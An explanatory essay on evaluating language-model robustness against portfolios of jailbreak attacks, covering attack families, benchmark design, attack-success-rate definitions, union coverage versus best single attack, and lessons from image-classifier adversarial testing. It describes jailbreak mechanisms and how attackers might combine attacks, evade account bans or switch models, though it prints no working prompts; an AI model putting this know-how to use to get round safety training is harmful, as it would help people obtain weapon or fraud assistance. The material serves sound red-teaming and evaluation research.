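# Evaluating model robustness against portfolios of jailbreak attacks

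## How jailbreak robustness is measured

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or writing a phishing message. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Jailbreak robustness is the degree to which a model keeps refusing when someone tries to jailbreak it. Testers usually measure it by running known attacks and counting how often each one succeeds, and their summaries often report the success rate of the strongest attack. A real attacker may have a portfolio, which is a set of attacks with a number of tries allotted to each, and needs only one attack to work. How much the strongest attack's rate understates the danger, if at all, depends first on what that rate measures.

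### Refusals and attacks

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. That comes from later training, in which developers push the model towards responses that people or other models rate as better. As Mazeika, Phan and colleagues explain in *HarmBench* (2024), this often gives the model a refusal mechanism, which identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs, so testing the model alone can give different results from testing the finished product.

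An attack is a method that rewrites a request or surrounds it with other material, in one turn or several, so that the model complies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry and academic consortium, separates "attacks" from "hazards", the harms that requests aim at. Testers can use the same attack for a request about fraud or one about explosives, and they can try many attacks on either request.

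Attacks that work by the same mechanism form a family. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, distinguish seven, given here under plainer names:

- Role play and persuasion present the request as part of a story, a procedure or an argument that makes it look legitimate.
- Template attacks start from complete, ready-made prompts and search through variations of them.
- Encoding and language attacks exploit weak spots of a particular model, such as ciphers or languages that its safety training barely covered.
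- Perturbation attacks make small changes to the surface of the text, for instance to word order or spacing.
- Attacks by another model have a second language model write the prompt and, in many cases, revise it after each refusal.
- Score-guided search picks text by following numerical signals from a model, such as its output probabilities or gradients.
- Multi-turn attacks build up context over a conversation until the model goes along.

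Some of these attacks need white-box access to the model's internal parameters. Most need only black-box access, in which the attacker sends text and reads the response.

There is no agreed list of attack families. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a taxonomy that grew out of a red-teaming challenge (an organised attempt to break models), has seven, including privilege escalation, cognitive overload and goal conflict. Maple and colleagues use eight categories for single-turn attacks alone and assign each attack to exactly one mechanism. Two attacks can therefore share a family in one scheme but not in another, so a tester's claim to have covered "five families" depends on the scheme as well as the attacks. To establish how different the attacks are in practice, testers need data on which requests each one succeeds on.

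### One evaluation from start to finish

The MLCommons benchmark illustrates the usual steps, starting with the choice of requests. From a public set of about 12,000 prompts, Maple and colleagues kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve models and ranked them by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 for each of eleven hazards, or 264 in total. The procedure deliberately favours requests that most models handle safely when asked plainly, so the sample isn't random. An attack can only be shown to work on a request that the model would otherwise handle safely.

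The team implemented twelve attacks that were either published or submitted by the community. Most attacks have adjustable parameters, and a configuration is one setting of those parameters. For each attack, the team tested a range of configurations on about 15 separate development prompts against three models and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. They then sent every request to eight open-weight models, once in its original wording and again in attacked form, with no follow-up turns. An attempt is one judged response to a request in attacked form.

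The judge, a person or program, decides whether an attack succeeded. Here it was a chain of language models that gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gave material help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale made the response a violation.

The share of violating responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack, averaged over models, hazards and the eleven attacks that the team could score. Role-play and template attacks reached 35.7%, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and perturbations stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%. For requests about violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. On three of the five larger models, the attacks lowered the share of unsafe responses, perhaps because those models recognised the attack or failed to decode it. The differences between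 attacks are more useful than the absolute figures, which are uncertain because the judge also flagged 37.9% of the responses that human annotators had labelled safe.

### Which requests, and what counts as success

Most published results come from a few sets of requests. AdvBench, released in 2023 with an early score-guided attack, is the oldest in wide use. It contains many near-duplicates, so later studies often use a cleaned subset of 50 requests. HarmBench has 510 requests, 400 text-only and 110 paired with images. JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), has 100 requests, including 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it. Because JailbreakBench draws on the other two sets, results on the three are not independent confirmations of one another.

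The sets also define success differently. HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the code it wrote does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. Under the MLCommons standard, a response counts if it endorses the harm or materially helps someone do it. Older studies often used keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

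*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judging procedure matters. It compares eight attacks under three procedures, using three small open models, two from 2023 and one from 2025. An attack that translates the request into a language with little training data ranked first under keyword matching, succeeding in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). It ranked last when a language model scored how specific and convincing the response was, succeeding in 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 responses selected for one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

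### The success table

The raw results of an evaluation fit in a table with a row for each request and a column for each attack. The entry y(i,a) is 1 if the judge counted attack a as successful on request i, and 0 if not. The table below shows invented results for five requests and three attacks.

| Request | Role play | Encoding | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
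| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASR | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the bottom row. For n requests,

ASR(a) = [y(1,a) + y(2,a) + … + y(n,a)] / n,

which is the average of one column. Averaging discards the information about *which* requests an attack broke. In the example, request 4 falls only to encoding, the attack with the lowest ASR, and nothing in the bottom row reveals it. A pooled figure such as the 18.65% above goes further and averages over the columns as well.

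The entries may also change from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. If p(i,a) is the probability that a single attempt with attack a on request i succeeds, then the observed y(i,a) is one draw from that probability, and an ASR from one attempt per request estimates the average of p(i,a) down the column. HarmBench and JailbreakBench avoid this noise by having the model always take its most probable next word. This makes results easier to reproduce, but they are weak evidence of how a deployed model that samples will behave.

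### Requests, not attempts

Attack success rate (ASR) can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests that are broken, and the two can differ when an attack gets several attempts per request. If an attack gets ten attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on each, 10% of the attempts succeed but every request is broken. The common convention, which Nguyen and colleagues write out as a formula, counts a request as broken if the judge counts any of up to K responses as a success. Mazeika and colleagues instead define ASR for a request as the share of its test prompts that succeed.

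The success rate under the any-of-K convention depends on K. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, this is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90, even though the attack is the same. The formula is only a guide for attacks that adapt after each refusal, because their attempts are not independent.

Two attacks with the same single-attempt ASR can have different ASRs after K attempts. Suppose one attack has p = 0.2 on every request, and another always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. Both have an expected single-attempt ASR of 20%, but after ten attempts the first should have broken about 89% of the requests and the second still 20%. A column average of single attempts cannot distinguish them, which is a reason to also examine the individual p(i,a).

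Published attacks differ widely in how many attempts they are allowed, and their rankings depend on these limits. In the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request could draw up to 25 responses from the model, while one that nests the request in layers of fiction got only one. On Vicuna, a model from 2023, the rewording attack led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. In that test they also cut it from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

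### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that an attack success rate (ASR), like a survival rate in a clinical trial, estimates an underlying quantity, and that two estimates can be meaningfully compared only if their underlying quantities are comparable. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the old one. These figures wouldn't show that the new drug is better if the first measured survival after two years and the second measured survival after three. The paper argues that red-teaming studies often don't define the quantity their ASRs estimate.

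To define the quantity an ASR measures, they specify a threat model and a rule for combining attempts into one verdict per request. The threat model includes a success criterion, which is an ideal rule for deciding which responses count as harmful. The actual judge only approximates this rule. The threat model also includes the distribution of requests from which the test set is supposedly sampled, and the attacker's conditions, including access to the model, information and resources. Two ASRs then support a claim about safety or attack strength if the quantities they measure are worth comparing and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately.

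Their main example of a mismatch comes from a 2023 paper on Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper reported an ASR of 89% for a method that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, a score-guided search, and concluded that varying the settings was more effective. But that method sampled 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, whereas GCG got one response. With 392 independent attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The 58-point difference may reflect a better attack or simply more tries, and we can't tell which from the two figures alone.

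The choice of requests can also make ASR misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities, taken from a large comparison of jailbreaks, against the OpenAI usage policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case. Seven requests were borderline, several of them because they asked whether the model *could* do something, and two were plainly acceptable. A high ASR on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Judges can also err more often on one model's responses than on another's, which creates a gap in ASR between two equally robust models.

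Requiring everyone to use the same requests, judge and number of attempts removes some mismatches, but it leaves open what the standard figure should represent. The label "Top-1 ASR" illustrates the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper using it, somewhat vaguely, for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack works, and another using it for the ASR of the single best variant. In the success table, the first is the average of the row maximums, and the second is the largest column average.

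Current testing of frontier models mostly measures how well each individual jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues published for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, calls a jailbreak universal if its attack success rate (ASR) exceeds 75% in at least one of five misuse domains, which include chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated average cost of finding one was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after the researchers added 500 expert-written jailbreaks.

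That count is a sensible way to find out whether a single jailbreak will work across a whole domain, but it is less informative about an attacker who has many jailbreaks and one particular request. A model would have a count of zero even if every jailbreak broke 60% of the requests, each a somewhat different 60%. The largest entry in each row is not obviously the right replacement, because it assumes the attacker knows in advance which attack will work or has enough attempts to try them all. This leaves open which quantity describes an attacker who can choose among attacks.

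## The best attack overall and the best attack for each request

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, studied a similar problem with ordinary algorithms. When several algorithms can do the same job, the problem is how to choose which one to run on a given case. The terms later developed for this problem apply to attacks with few changes.

### Single best and virtual best

For almost every hard computational problem that people have studied closely, different algorithms do best on different instances. An instance is one particular case of a problem, such as one set of delivery stops to route. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection*, a survey of the field by Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), researchers can rarely predict from theory which algorithm suits which instance. They therefore compare two benchmarks. The single best solver is the algorithm with the best average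 performance over a set of instances. The virtual best solver, also called an oracle, is an imaginary algorithm that always uses whichever real algorithm does best on each instance. The gap between the two is the most that anyone could gain by choosing an algorithm for each instance instead of always running the single best solver.

According to *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022), the virtual best can be reached either by using a perfect rule to choose an algorithm or by running every algorithm in parallel. Running all n algorithms requires no insight into which one to choose, but it takes about n times the computing power, as Kerschke and colleagues point out.

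The gap between the best algorithm overall and the best algorithm for each problem depends on which algorithms are in the set. Dietrich and Doerr (2024), in *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models*, ran eight optimisation algorithms on 11,920 test functions. One algorithm was the best on about 56% of the functions, and the gap was small. In smaller sets, dropping the overall winner could widen the gap a lot, while dropping any other algorithm could only shrink it. A wide gap can therefore mean that the algorithms complement each other well, or just that none of them is very good alone.

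To apply this to jailbreaks, replace instances with requests and algorithms with attacks. Solver researchers usually try to minimise running time, whereas an attacker wants to maximise success, so "best" now means highest. With p(i,a) as the probability that attack a succeeds on request i, the two benchmarks are:

best single attack = max over a of [average over i of p(i,a)]

virtual best attack = average over i of [max over a of p(i,a)]

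The formulas apply the same two operations in opposite orders. The second formula's value can't be smaller than the first's, because on each request the maximum over attacks is at least as high as the value for any fixed attack.

If every p(i,a) is either 0 or 1, the virtual best equals union coverage, the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. If success is partly random, union coverage can be higher. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2020) defines the oracle by expected performance, so its choice of attack depends on the probability of success and not on the actual outcome. If two attacks each have a 50% chance on some request, the oracle picks one and succeeds half the time, but an attacker who tries both succeeds 75% of the time if the outcomes are independent. The example below uses fixed outcomes to avoid this difference.

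### Three levels of choice

"The best attack" can mean three things, depending on what the attacker knows:

- The best attack across models has the highest average ASR over a range of models. Someone who picks an attack from a published comparison, without testing it on the target, is choosing at this level.
- The best attack for this model has the highest ASR on the model under test. This is the best single attack, and finding it takes some testing on that model.
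- The best attack for each request is the one an oracle would pick, and it may change from one request to the next.

Sometimes the best attack across models is also the best on each of them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 requests, counting a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. A tree search, in which a second language model writes many candidate prompts and develops the promising ones, had the highest ASR on all three models. It succeeded on 8.5% of the requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

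The ranking of attacks can change when the models are more varied. The networking company Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast had ASRs more than 54 percentage points higher under multi-turn attacks, but three Amazon Nova models were more vulnerable to single-turn ones. An attacker who always used the type that did better on average would do worse than necessary on some models. In their July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues found the same kind of variation among the individual techniques that experts combined into jailbreaks. Some techniques helped across models and domains, while others helped only in some of them.

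Franco's results also show that the best overall attack against a model needn't be the best for every kind of request. Against Opus 4.8, an attack that keeps rewriting one prompt after each refusal broke 18.5% of the cybersecurity requests, compared with 11.4% for tree search. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite broke 15.7% of the requests about crime and economic harm, compared with 11.3% for tree search. An attacker who knew only a request's category could therefore do better than one who always used the best overall attack. Choosing by category is still much coarser than choosing by request, and the testers chose the harm categories, which may not match what makes an attack work.

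### A worked example

Suppose there are ten requests and four attacks. Attack A breaks requests 1 to 6, B breaks requests 1 to 5, C breaks requests 5 to 8, and D breaks only request 9. The success table below groups requests with identical rows.

| Requests | A | B | C | D | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
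| 7–8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASR | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 90% |

The best single attack is A, with an ASR of 60%. Union coverage is 90%, since at least one of the four attacks succeeds on every request except request 10. The union gap, which is union coverage minus the ASR of the best single attack, is 30 percentage points.

B has the second-highest ASR but adds nothing to A, because A already breaks every request that B does. D has by far the lowest ASR but is the only attack that breaks request 9. We can also reproduce what Dietrich and Doerr saw by removing A. The other three attacks still cover 90% of the requests, but the best single ASR falls to 50%, so the gap between the two grows to 40 points. The attacker has gained nothing, so the gap shouldn't be read as a measure of danger without the coverage.

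If a report gives only the ASRs, they still put limits on union coverage:

highest ASR ≤ union coverage ≤ the smaller of 1 and the sum of the ASRs

The lower limit holds because the portfolio breaks every request that its best attack breaks. The upper limit is the sum of the ASRs, capped at 100%. The sum counts each broken request once for every attack that breaks it, so it is at least as large as the union coverage. In the example, the ASRs sum to 160%, so from the ASRs alone we can conclude only that union coverage is between 60% and 100%.

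Coverage equals the best attack's success rate when that attack breaks every request the others break, as with A and B alone. It equals the sum of the attacks' success rates when no two attacks break the same request, as with A and D alone, which together cover 70%.

On Fable 5.1, tree search broke 685 of Franco's 7,826 requests and persuasion broke 597. Together they broke at least 685 (8.8%), if tree search broke every request that persuasion did, and at most 1,282 (16.4%), if they had no requests in common. Adding up the higher of the two counts in each of Franco's ten categories raises the minimum to 732 (9.4%). The combined ASR could therefore be barely above tree search's own or nearly twice as high, and only results for individual requests can show where in that range it falls.

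### Why the best single ASR may understate risk

The argument that an attacker is more dangerous than the best single ASR suggests has four premises:

1. The attacker can try several attacks.
2. The attacker can tell when one has worked.
3. Nobody stops the attacker between attempts.
4. The attacks break different requests.

If all four assumptions hold, and outcomes are fixed as in the example, the attacker's success rate on a request is the union coverage. Each assumption is open to challenge.

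I think moderately skilled attackers can try several attacks, but I doubt that casual ones can. Many attackers may know only one or two tricks, and Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. But the mechanisms behind these jailbreaks are still available. The team gathered 67 building blocks, mostly from papers, public code and online communities, which can form over 100 million valid combinations. Franco's attacks needed no human expert because an openly available model without safety training wrote them. Anyone who can run this kind of software has several attacks to try.

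Recognising success is harder. A logic-puzzle solver's answer is easy to check, but an answer about chemistry may not be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that non-experts usually can't verify scientific claims themselves. If four attacks produce one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, an evaluation counts the request as broken, but a non-expert may well act on a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that participants in the company's public test of the same defence learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

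This objection is strong for weapons and other technical projects, where a mistake may show up late or not at all, but weak for requests whose results are easy to check. A fraudster can read a phishing message and see that it is usable, and an attacker can test a program by running it. Even attackers who can't judge the answers can recognise plain refusals and try another attack, so they can still get some use from a portfolio. How much union coverage overstates their success depends on how often attacks produce answers that are wrong but look right.

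Developers can also limit how fast an account sends requests, or ban it. Anthropic mentions watching for users who repeatedly trigger its filters and investigating them. Suppose the attacker in the example tries A, then C, then D, stopping at the first success, and each failure carries a 20% chance of a ban that ends work on that request. The attacker breaks requests 1 to 6 on the first try, requests 7 and 8 with probability 0.8, and request 9 with probability 0.8², or 0.64. Expected coverage falls from 90% to 82%. With a 50% chance of a ban, it falls to about 73%, which is still above the 60% from A alone.

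The calculation assumes that a banned attacker starts afresh on the next request. A lasting ban would hinder attackers more, but they may be able to open new accounts, and Timm and colleagues warn that someone stopped by one model's safeguards can look for another model. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer has no account to ban. Bans and rate limits are therefore a reason to estimate coverage after a realistic number of failures, not to assume that every attacker gets exactly one try. Franco's figures don't account for monitoring, and Franco expected real-world success to be lower for that reason.

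The remaining worry is that different attacks mostly break the same requests because they exploit the same few weak spots in a model, in which case adding attacks to the portfolio does little. There is some evidence for this. Timm and colleagues found that jailbreaks assembled by an expert succeeded more often than random combinations, but both tended to do best on the same pairs of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten pairs. They concluded that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of weak points.

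That comparison is between domains, though, and two attacks can have the same success rate in a domain while breaking entirely different requests. In Franco's counts for Fable 5.1, persuasion broke 160 requests about crime and economic harm and tree search broke 115 from the same set of requests, so persuasion broke at least 45 that tree search missed. A second run of tree search might have broken some of those 45, in which case the benefit came from trying again and not from using a different attack. Testers can check this premise more directly than the other three, because it concerns the attacks and the model and not the attacker's circumstances.

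### When the best single ASR is the right figure

The best single ASR describes an attacker who gets one try per request and can't tell which attack suits it. Such an attacker can do no better than use A every time and succeed on 60% of the requests. An oracle that also gets only one try per request would reach 90%, and an attacker with some ability to predict which attack will work would score somewhere in between.

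The figure also matters to someone looking for a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. They worry that a model could help non-experts do things that normally take expertise. They think non-experts would need accurate information they don't have to check, answers to most of the distinct questions a project raises, and enough detail to act on. A universal jailbreak provides all of this. The attacker also doesn't have to experiment on each new question, and can share the jailbreak with many others.

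The ASR of the strongest attack shows how close anyone has come to a universal jailbreak, and the number of attacks above a threshold shows how easy such jailbreaks are to find. Union coverage would be misleading here, because it can reach 100% with a hundred attacks that each break a different 1% of the requests, none of which is worth sharing. Of 500 combinations that the expert working with Timm and colleagues assembled, 385 met the team's 75% standard for universality against Grok 4.5 and 231 met it against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The jailbreaks from random search tended to work in only one domain, while the expert's more often worked in three or more, so attacks called "universal" can differ quite a bit in how many domains they cover.

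Developers have built prizes around the same idea. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The following spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions. It set no fixed prize for using several prompts, but allowed for smaller awards for partial wins. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the main prize to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. Paying most for a universal jailbreak makes sense if that is the worst thing a tester could find, but it gives testers less reason to report a set of narrower attacks that together get the model to answer every question.

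### A project that needs several answers

Such a collection may be enough for an attacker with a particular project. Suppose the project needs answers to five requests, drawn independently from a large pool with the same success rates as the ten in the example. An attacker who uses only A gets all five answers with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, while one who can use whichever attack works on each request gets them with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The gap grows from 30 points on a single request to 51 points on the project, and the second attacker is more than seven times as likely to finish.

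None of the four attacks is universal by the 75% standard. A jailbreak that barely met that standard would complete the project about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), less than half as often as the portfolio.

The 59% figure depends heavily on the assumption that success on one request is independent of success on the others. The steps of a real project are likely to resemble one another, so an attack that breaks one may tend to break the rest. In the extreme case, where each attack breaks either all five requests or none, the chance of finishing is 60% with A and 90% with the portfolio, and the gap is back to 30 points. Testers could avoid assuming either extreme by grouping requests into realistic projects and counting how many projects an attacker can finish.

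An attacker with a portfolio also has to recognise the right answer to each of the five requests. If the attacker picks out a working answer 80% of the time, independently for each request, the chance of completing the project drops from 59% to about 19%, or (0.9 × 0.8)⁵. Sharma and colleagues' emphasis on universal jailbreaks is most convincing here, because a non-expert with one jailbreak that others have already shown to be reliable may do better than one with several unreliable attacks and no way to compare their answers. The argument is weaker for an expert who needs help with only a few steps.

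Anthropic's public test in February 2025 shows that the two ways of counting can differ. The company protected a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters and invited people to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them cleared all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case, partly because some questions had needed substantial changes to the prompt. The other two hadn't met its criteria for universality. The test therefore had four successes if we count everyone who obtained every answer, but only one if we count clearly universal jailbreaks. All four knew from the grader's feedback which answers were good enough, so the result probably overstates what a non-expert working alone could have done.

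## Rules for combining the results of several attacks

Testers turn a success table into one number using the highest single ASR, union coverage or other rules, and the same table can give very different results depending on the rule. In the formulas below, y(i,a) is again 1 if attack a succeeded on request i and 0 if not, and m is the number of attacks. The last column applies each rule to the ten-request example, in which attacks A, B, C and D had ASRs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 10%.

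| Rule | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | average over a of ASR(a) | 40% |
| Highest single ASR | max over a of ASR(a) | 60% |
| Worst case per request | average over i of [max over a of y(i,a)] | 90% |
| Worst tenth of attacks per request | average over i of [mean of the t largest y(i,a)], with t = m/10 rounded up | 90% |
| Success within k attempts | share of requests on which any of the first k attempts succeeds | 60%, 80% and 90% for k = 1, 2 and 3, trying A, then C, then D |

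### What attacker each rule describes

The mean is the chance that an attacker succeeds by picking an attack from the list at random and trying it once. Hardly anyone would attack a model this way, but the mean is a reasonable way to check whether successive versions of a model are improving against a fixed list. However, useless attacks lower the mean. If testers added sixteen attacks that never work to the example, the mean would fall from 40% to 8%, although the model would be just as easy to break. The highest single ASR and the worst case would stay the same.

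The highest single-attack ASR applies to an attacker who uses the best attack once on every request. The worst case per request, also called union coverage, applies to an attacker who can try every attack on each request and recognise a success.

OpenAI used the worst-tenth rule in earlier system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Its version, goodness@0.1, measures a model's safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each request. With four attacks, t rounds up to 1 and the rule gives the same 90% as the worst case. With the sixteen useless attacks added, t is 2 and the figure drops to 75%, because at least two attacks succeed on each of requests 1 to 6, which count in full, but only one succeeds on each of requests 7, 8 and 9, which count half.

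This rule fits an attacker who can narrow the list to the best few attacks for a request but then has to guess among them. Its main advantage is probably the practical one of limiting the effect of judge errors. A single wrong verdict can turn a safe request into a broken one under the worst-case rule, but it changes that request's score by only 1/t under the worst-tenth rule. The drawback is that the rule also discounts real successes that only one attack achieves. If one attack in a list of twenty broke every request and the other nineteen broke none, the worst-tenth score would be 50%, even though the first attack was a perfect universal jailbreak.

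Success within k attempts describes an attacker who gives up, or gets banned, after k tries. The order of the attacks matters here. An attacker who tries A and then C has broken 80% of the requests after two attempts, but one who works down the list by ASR, trying A and then B, is still at 60%. If responses are random and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes k(a) attempts with each attack a breaks request i with probability

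1 − product over a of [1 − p(i,a)]^k(a),

and the overall figure is the average over requests. The rule also works without a fixed list of attacks, so testers can apply it to an attacker who changes approach after every refusal.

### How image researchers came to count the worst case

Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that label pictures, faced the same choice of rules several years earlier. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Many methods can find such alterations, and papers proposing a defence often listed the classifier's error rate under each one.

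Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticised two ways of reporting the results of several attacks. The first is to list the error rates without combining them. A defence with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% can look strong because it holds up against two of the three attacks, but an attacker would use the third. The second is to report only the highest rate. Goodfellow imagined n pictures and n attacks, each of which fools the classifier on a different picture. The highest error rate for any single attack is then 1/n, although an attacker who chose the right attack for each picture would succeed every time. As n grows, the gap between the reported rate and the true rate approaches 100 percentage points. Goodfellow recommended "attack bundling", which means running every attack on every picture, keeping the one that works best on each picture, and then averaging the results.

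This argument shows that the gap *can* be huge, not that it usually is. In Goodfellow's own demonstration, on a classifier of handwritten digits, the bundle combined a search that used little compute, a version of the same search that used more, and random noise. It was only slightly stronger than the higher-compute search alone, though running the searches from several random starting points made the bundle stronger still.

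Goodfellow also described attackers for whom bundling is unrealistic, such as one who doesn't know the picture in advance and has little time to alter it. An attacker who can't test anything on the target can partly make up for this by trying the attacks on other models and using the version of each picture that fools the most of them.

Carlini and colleagues gave similar advice a few months later in a set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They considered results for each input strictly more useful than results for each attack, though they conceded that the worst single attack often comes very close to the per-input worst case. One reason they gave was that separate rates for each attack can fail to show which of two defences is more robust, because one may hold up better against the first attack and the other against the second. Counting the worst case for each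 input ranks them, provided that both face the same kind of attacker.

Carlini and colleagues also used results for individual inputs to find faulty tests. A white-box attack should succeed on nearly every input where a black-box attack succeeds. If the black-box attack succeeds on many images where the white-box attack fails, the defence is probably interfering with the white-box attack's search without making the classifier more robust. They also preferred a short table of diverse attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of similar ones, because nearly identical attacks add little.

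### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned this approach into a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model. Two follow the classifier's gradients but measure progress differently, a third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

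Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models had lower robust accuracy, the share of pictures still classified correctly under attack, than their original papers reported. All 49 models always give the same output for the same picture. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those.

Counting the worst case for each image accounted for little of this. Croce and Hein published results for each attack, so the combined result can be compared with that of the best single attack on the same model. The two differed by less than half a percentage point on 39 of the 46 models in their main table, and the largest difference was 2.2 points.

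The bigger benefit of having four attacks was that each model had at least one that worked well against it. On one model, accuracy was 89% under one of the gradient searches and 0% under the other. The most reliable of the four attacks fell almost 12 points short of the best attack on some model, and the worst shortfalls of the other three were 59, 70 and 89 points. Finding the right attack for each model mattered much more than finding the right one for each picture. A tester who ran all four attacks and reported the highest success rate would have been nearly right, but one who ran only a single attack could have been badly wrong.

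A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses, and Croce and Hein proposed theirs only as a minimum test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on 13 recently published defences whose original evaluations had tried attacks adapted to each defence. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. The worst case over any fixed set is therefore a lower limit on how often an attacker could succeed.

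### Larger gaps between more varied attacks

For each model, the four attacks in AutoAttack all search within the same limit, such as a maximum change to any pixel, so it isn't surprising that the best attack finds most of what the others find. Attacks that alter images in different ways may overlap less.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained classifiers to withstand altered pictures under three limits: on the largest change to any pixel, on the square root of the summed squared changes, and on the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Two simple training methods run a separate search under each limit, then train on either the worst result or all three. The team's method runs one combined search, which tries a move of each kind at every step and keeps the one that raises the classifier's loss the most. In scoring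 the classifiers, they counted a picture as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack.

The table shows robust accuracy on handwritten digits. The means are simple averages of the three columns before them.

| Training method | Largest change | Overall distance | Sum of changes | Mean | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of three searches | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
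| All three searches | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| One combined search | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 58.4% |

The two simple methods have almost the same mean, but their worst cases differ by more than 7 points. The first method's worst case is 8.9 points below the lowest of the three separate accuracies, about four times the largest gap in AutoAttack's main results. A classifier that the team trained against the first limit alone did even worse, keeping 90.3% accuracy under that limit but only 3.7% under all attacks.

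The size of the gap also depends on the classifier and the pictures. On a set of small colour photographs, Maini and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy to 47.0%, from 40.6% with the better of the simple methods. The classifier produced by their combined search had a worst-case accuracy 1 point below its lowest separate accuracy, compared with 4.3 points on the digits. Even with the same three limits, the highest single success rate approximated the worst case well on the photographs but noticeably less well on the digits.

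Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested a much wider range of alterations. They attacked 16 defended models with 9 types of attack, including distortions of shape and colour, at 20 strengths each. For each attack, they scored a model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference model trained against that attack. The highest average score was 67.76, which showed that defences had made progress on average, but the highest worst-case score was 3.30, so every model was still nearly helpless against at least one attack. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked only fourth to sixth on average score.

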